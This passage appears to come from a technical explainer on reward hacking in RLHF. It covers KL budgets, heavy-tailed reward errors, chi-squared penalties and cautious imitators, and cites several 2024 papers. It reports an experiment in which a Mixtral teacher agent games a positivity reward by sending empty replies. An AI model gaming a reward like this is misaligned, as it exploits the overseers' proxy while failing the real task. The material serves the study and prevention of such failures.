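where $p$ is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ is the square-root law from the discussion of what a budget allows. The other part comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and even the best of those is only so far above average.

If $p$ is 1%, 600 comparisons can support a budget of about 2.6 nats, and 300,000 can support about 8.7 nats. Using 500 times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 84%.

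To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, and one based on $\sqrt M$ explained 80%. But a formula based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when random noise changed a third of the labels. With noise-free labels and larger proxies, the advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ was statistically significant.

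The experiments are good evidence that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The test of how peak reward grows with the data supports the rule for setting $K$ only indirectly. In the theory, true reward levels off once the budget exceeds what the data can support, because the proof uses the best possible estimate of the reward, so the theory doesn't explain why true reward falls when a real proxy is wrong. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual reinforcement learning to future work.

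### When a tiny budget allows an enormous error

Suppose that a reward is the sum of true quality and an error, and that the chance of an error above $M$ is $1/M^2$. An error above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. Moving 0.0001 of the probability to such responses adds at least 100 to the average reward, since 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100. With the changed model first, the divergence is only

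$$0.0001\,\ln\frac{0.0001}{10^{-12}}+0.9999\,\ln 0.9999\approx0.0017\text{ nats}$$

Rarer and larger errors make this worse:

| Errors above | Probability moved there | Added to average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | At least 100 | 0.0017 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | At least 100 | 0.00002 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | At least 10,000 | 0.0003 |

The gain in the last row is a hundred times the gain in the first, with about a sixth of the divergence. The model is the same as before on all but a tiny fraction of responses, so its true quality has hardly changed.

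Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some model reaches the target within the budget. A heavy tail means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error in the reward has a heavy tail but true quality doesn't, the reward can grow without limit as the divergence shrinks to zero, while quality ends up no higher than the original model's.

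Light-tailed errors are much harder to exploit. If the chance of an error above $M$ is $e^{-M}$, raising the average error by 100 takes at least 95 nats. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase takes 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if a light-tailed error is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average quality of the best model without limit.

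The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad models exist within the budget, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In the example, training would almost never come across a one-in-a-trillion response by chance. Kwa and colleagues still expect trouble under a fixed KL budget, arguing that a model at its limit can get more reward by making its errors more extreme, which needs little extra KL, and by letting quality fall to free up that KL. This is plausible for a capable optimiser, but they support it only with an informal example.

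### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The result for the chat model's text is more relevant, because training starts from a model that already writes coherent text.

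A direct search for sequences that the larger reward model would overrate found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. But its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, so using it in 1% of responses would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The tests of these two reward models therefore showed no sign of the catastrophic case, although a better search might find more extreme scores.

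Light tails alone don't guarantee good results, because errors can depend on quality. In an example based on one from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes large errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from that middle range, so selecting them can't raise quality by more than one standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

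A developer can rule out the heavy-tail problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range. Pinsker's inequality then bounds how far the average reward can move for a given KL budget. Capping the reward works well when extreme scores are mostly mistakes, but badly when extreme outcomes matter. In trading, for example, a capped reward penalizes a huge loss no more than a large one. A capped reward can also still score flattering answers above correct ones.

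### Limiting chi-squared divergence instead

Another response is to change the measure. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]-1$$

A response that becomes a million times as likely contributes 13.8 to the average in KL divergence, but a million to the average in chi-squared divergence. In the first row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is 0.0017 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

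Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that KL is too weak because it doesn't track how well the training data cover the new model's responses. They measure coverage by the average probability ratio, which is the chi-squared divergence plus one. Suppose a reward model is wrong by 100 points on one in a million of the original model's responses and right on the rest. Its root-mean-square error on the original model's text is only 0.1, so it looks accurate. A KL budget of 1 nat lets the bad responses reach 9.5% of the new model's output, which makes the average error 9.5 points. A chi-squared limit of 8 keeps them below 0.3%, and the average error is then at most about 0.28 points.

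The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the average error under the new model is at most the original root-mean-square error multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. In this example, that bound is 0.3. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. They change one line of its loss to add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and prove that the resulting model does nearly as well as any model that the data cover well. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on an underlying reward. They also show that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general.

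Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward on the original model's behaviour. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an unrelated part with the same scale. Cauchy–Schwarz says that no intervention can move the average of that unrelated part by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

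$$\text{true gain}\ge\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. A proxy gain of 0.3 guarantees only that true reward hasn't fallen. The bound requires the rewards to have finite variance. Errors with a tail of $1/M^2$ just miss this condition. Errors with a tail of $1/M^3$ meet it, but the tail is still heavy enough for a model to exploit the errors within a KL budget.

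Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in a chatbot and several simulators. They applied each penalty either to the choice of action in each situation or to how often the system visits each situation and takes each action there. For a chatbot that answers once, the two are equivalent. The table shows the median true reward across five runs at the best setting for each penalty, and higher is better:

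| Task | Original | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on choices | KL on situations and actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |

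For the chatbot, either penalty prevented a collapse. Chi-squared scored only 0.13 higher than KL, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, although the chi-squared results varied less. These results strongly support using a penalty, but only weakly support choosing chi-squared over KL. In the insulin simulator, whether the penalty covered situations as well as choices mattered far more than which divergence it used. Slightly lower doses looked similar to the original choices but led to patients with dangerous glucose levels. Small changes in a language-model agent's choices could also lead to harmful situations.

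Chi-squared divergence is also hard to use for long responses. The dinner choice has a chi-squared divergence of 0.0625. Over a hundred independent choices like it, the KL divergence adds up to 2.8 nats, but the chi-squared divergence compounds to about 430. A few rare responses can dominate the average that defines chi-squared, so sampling may badly underestimate it. A developer may therefore want a KL budget for the whole response, with a separate limit on how much more likely any one response can become.

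### When the original model is an uncertain imitator

These protections all treat the original model as a safe reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions this for models that learned by imitating people. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a 1% probability because it hasn't seen enough data to rule the action out. The divergence from people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A new model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it still takes the action 1% of the time. With a budget of about 4.6 nats measured from the imitator, the new model could take the action every time.

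Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, then start maximising the reward. No past data can count against it. If describing the switch took 20 extra bits, this explanation would have about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. A model that followed it would diverge from the imitator by at most about 14 nats over the rest of its run. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and they prove that this improvement is extraordinarily slow.

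They also ran an experiment with a hard KL budget. An agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral also wrote the student's replies and was the original model against which KL was measured. A fixed penalty had been hard to tune because it either failed to restrain a successful strategy or prevented learning. They therefore built the agent so that it couldn't exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

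With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty replies. The student then stayed silent too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies, because after those the original model also predicted more silence. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent even more often, although its divergence per token was lower.

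This shows that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is enough for a lasting switch to bad behaviour, which fits the earlier calculations about early choices. It is weaker evidence for the theorem. Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator, the reward was crude, and the team dropped one of four 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded, whereas the theorem would require it to be simple because it maximised the reward.

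They don't conclude that developers should replace KL with another measure. A limit on total variation distance would be worse, because the model would get the most reward by moving probability to the highest-reward actions, including ones the original model would never take. A finite limit on KL divergence, with the changed model as the first argument, at least rules out those actions.

The proposed remedy is to use a cautious imitator as the reference instead. The imitator keeps several plausible models of people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. If the resulting probabilities sum to less than one, the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the trained model's divergence from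 real people can't exceed its divergence from the imitator, so a budget on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from real people.

Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same explanation.
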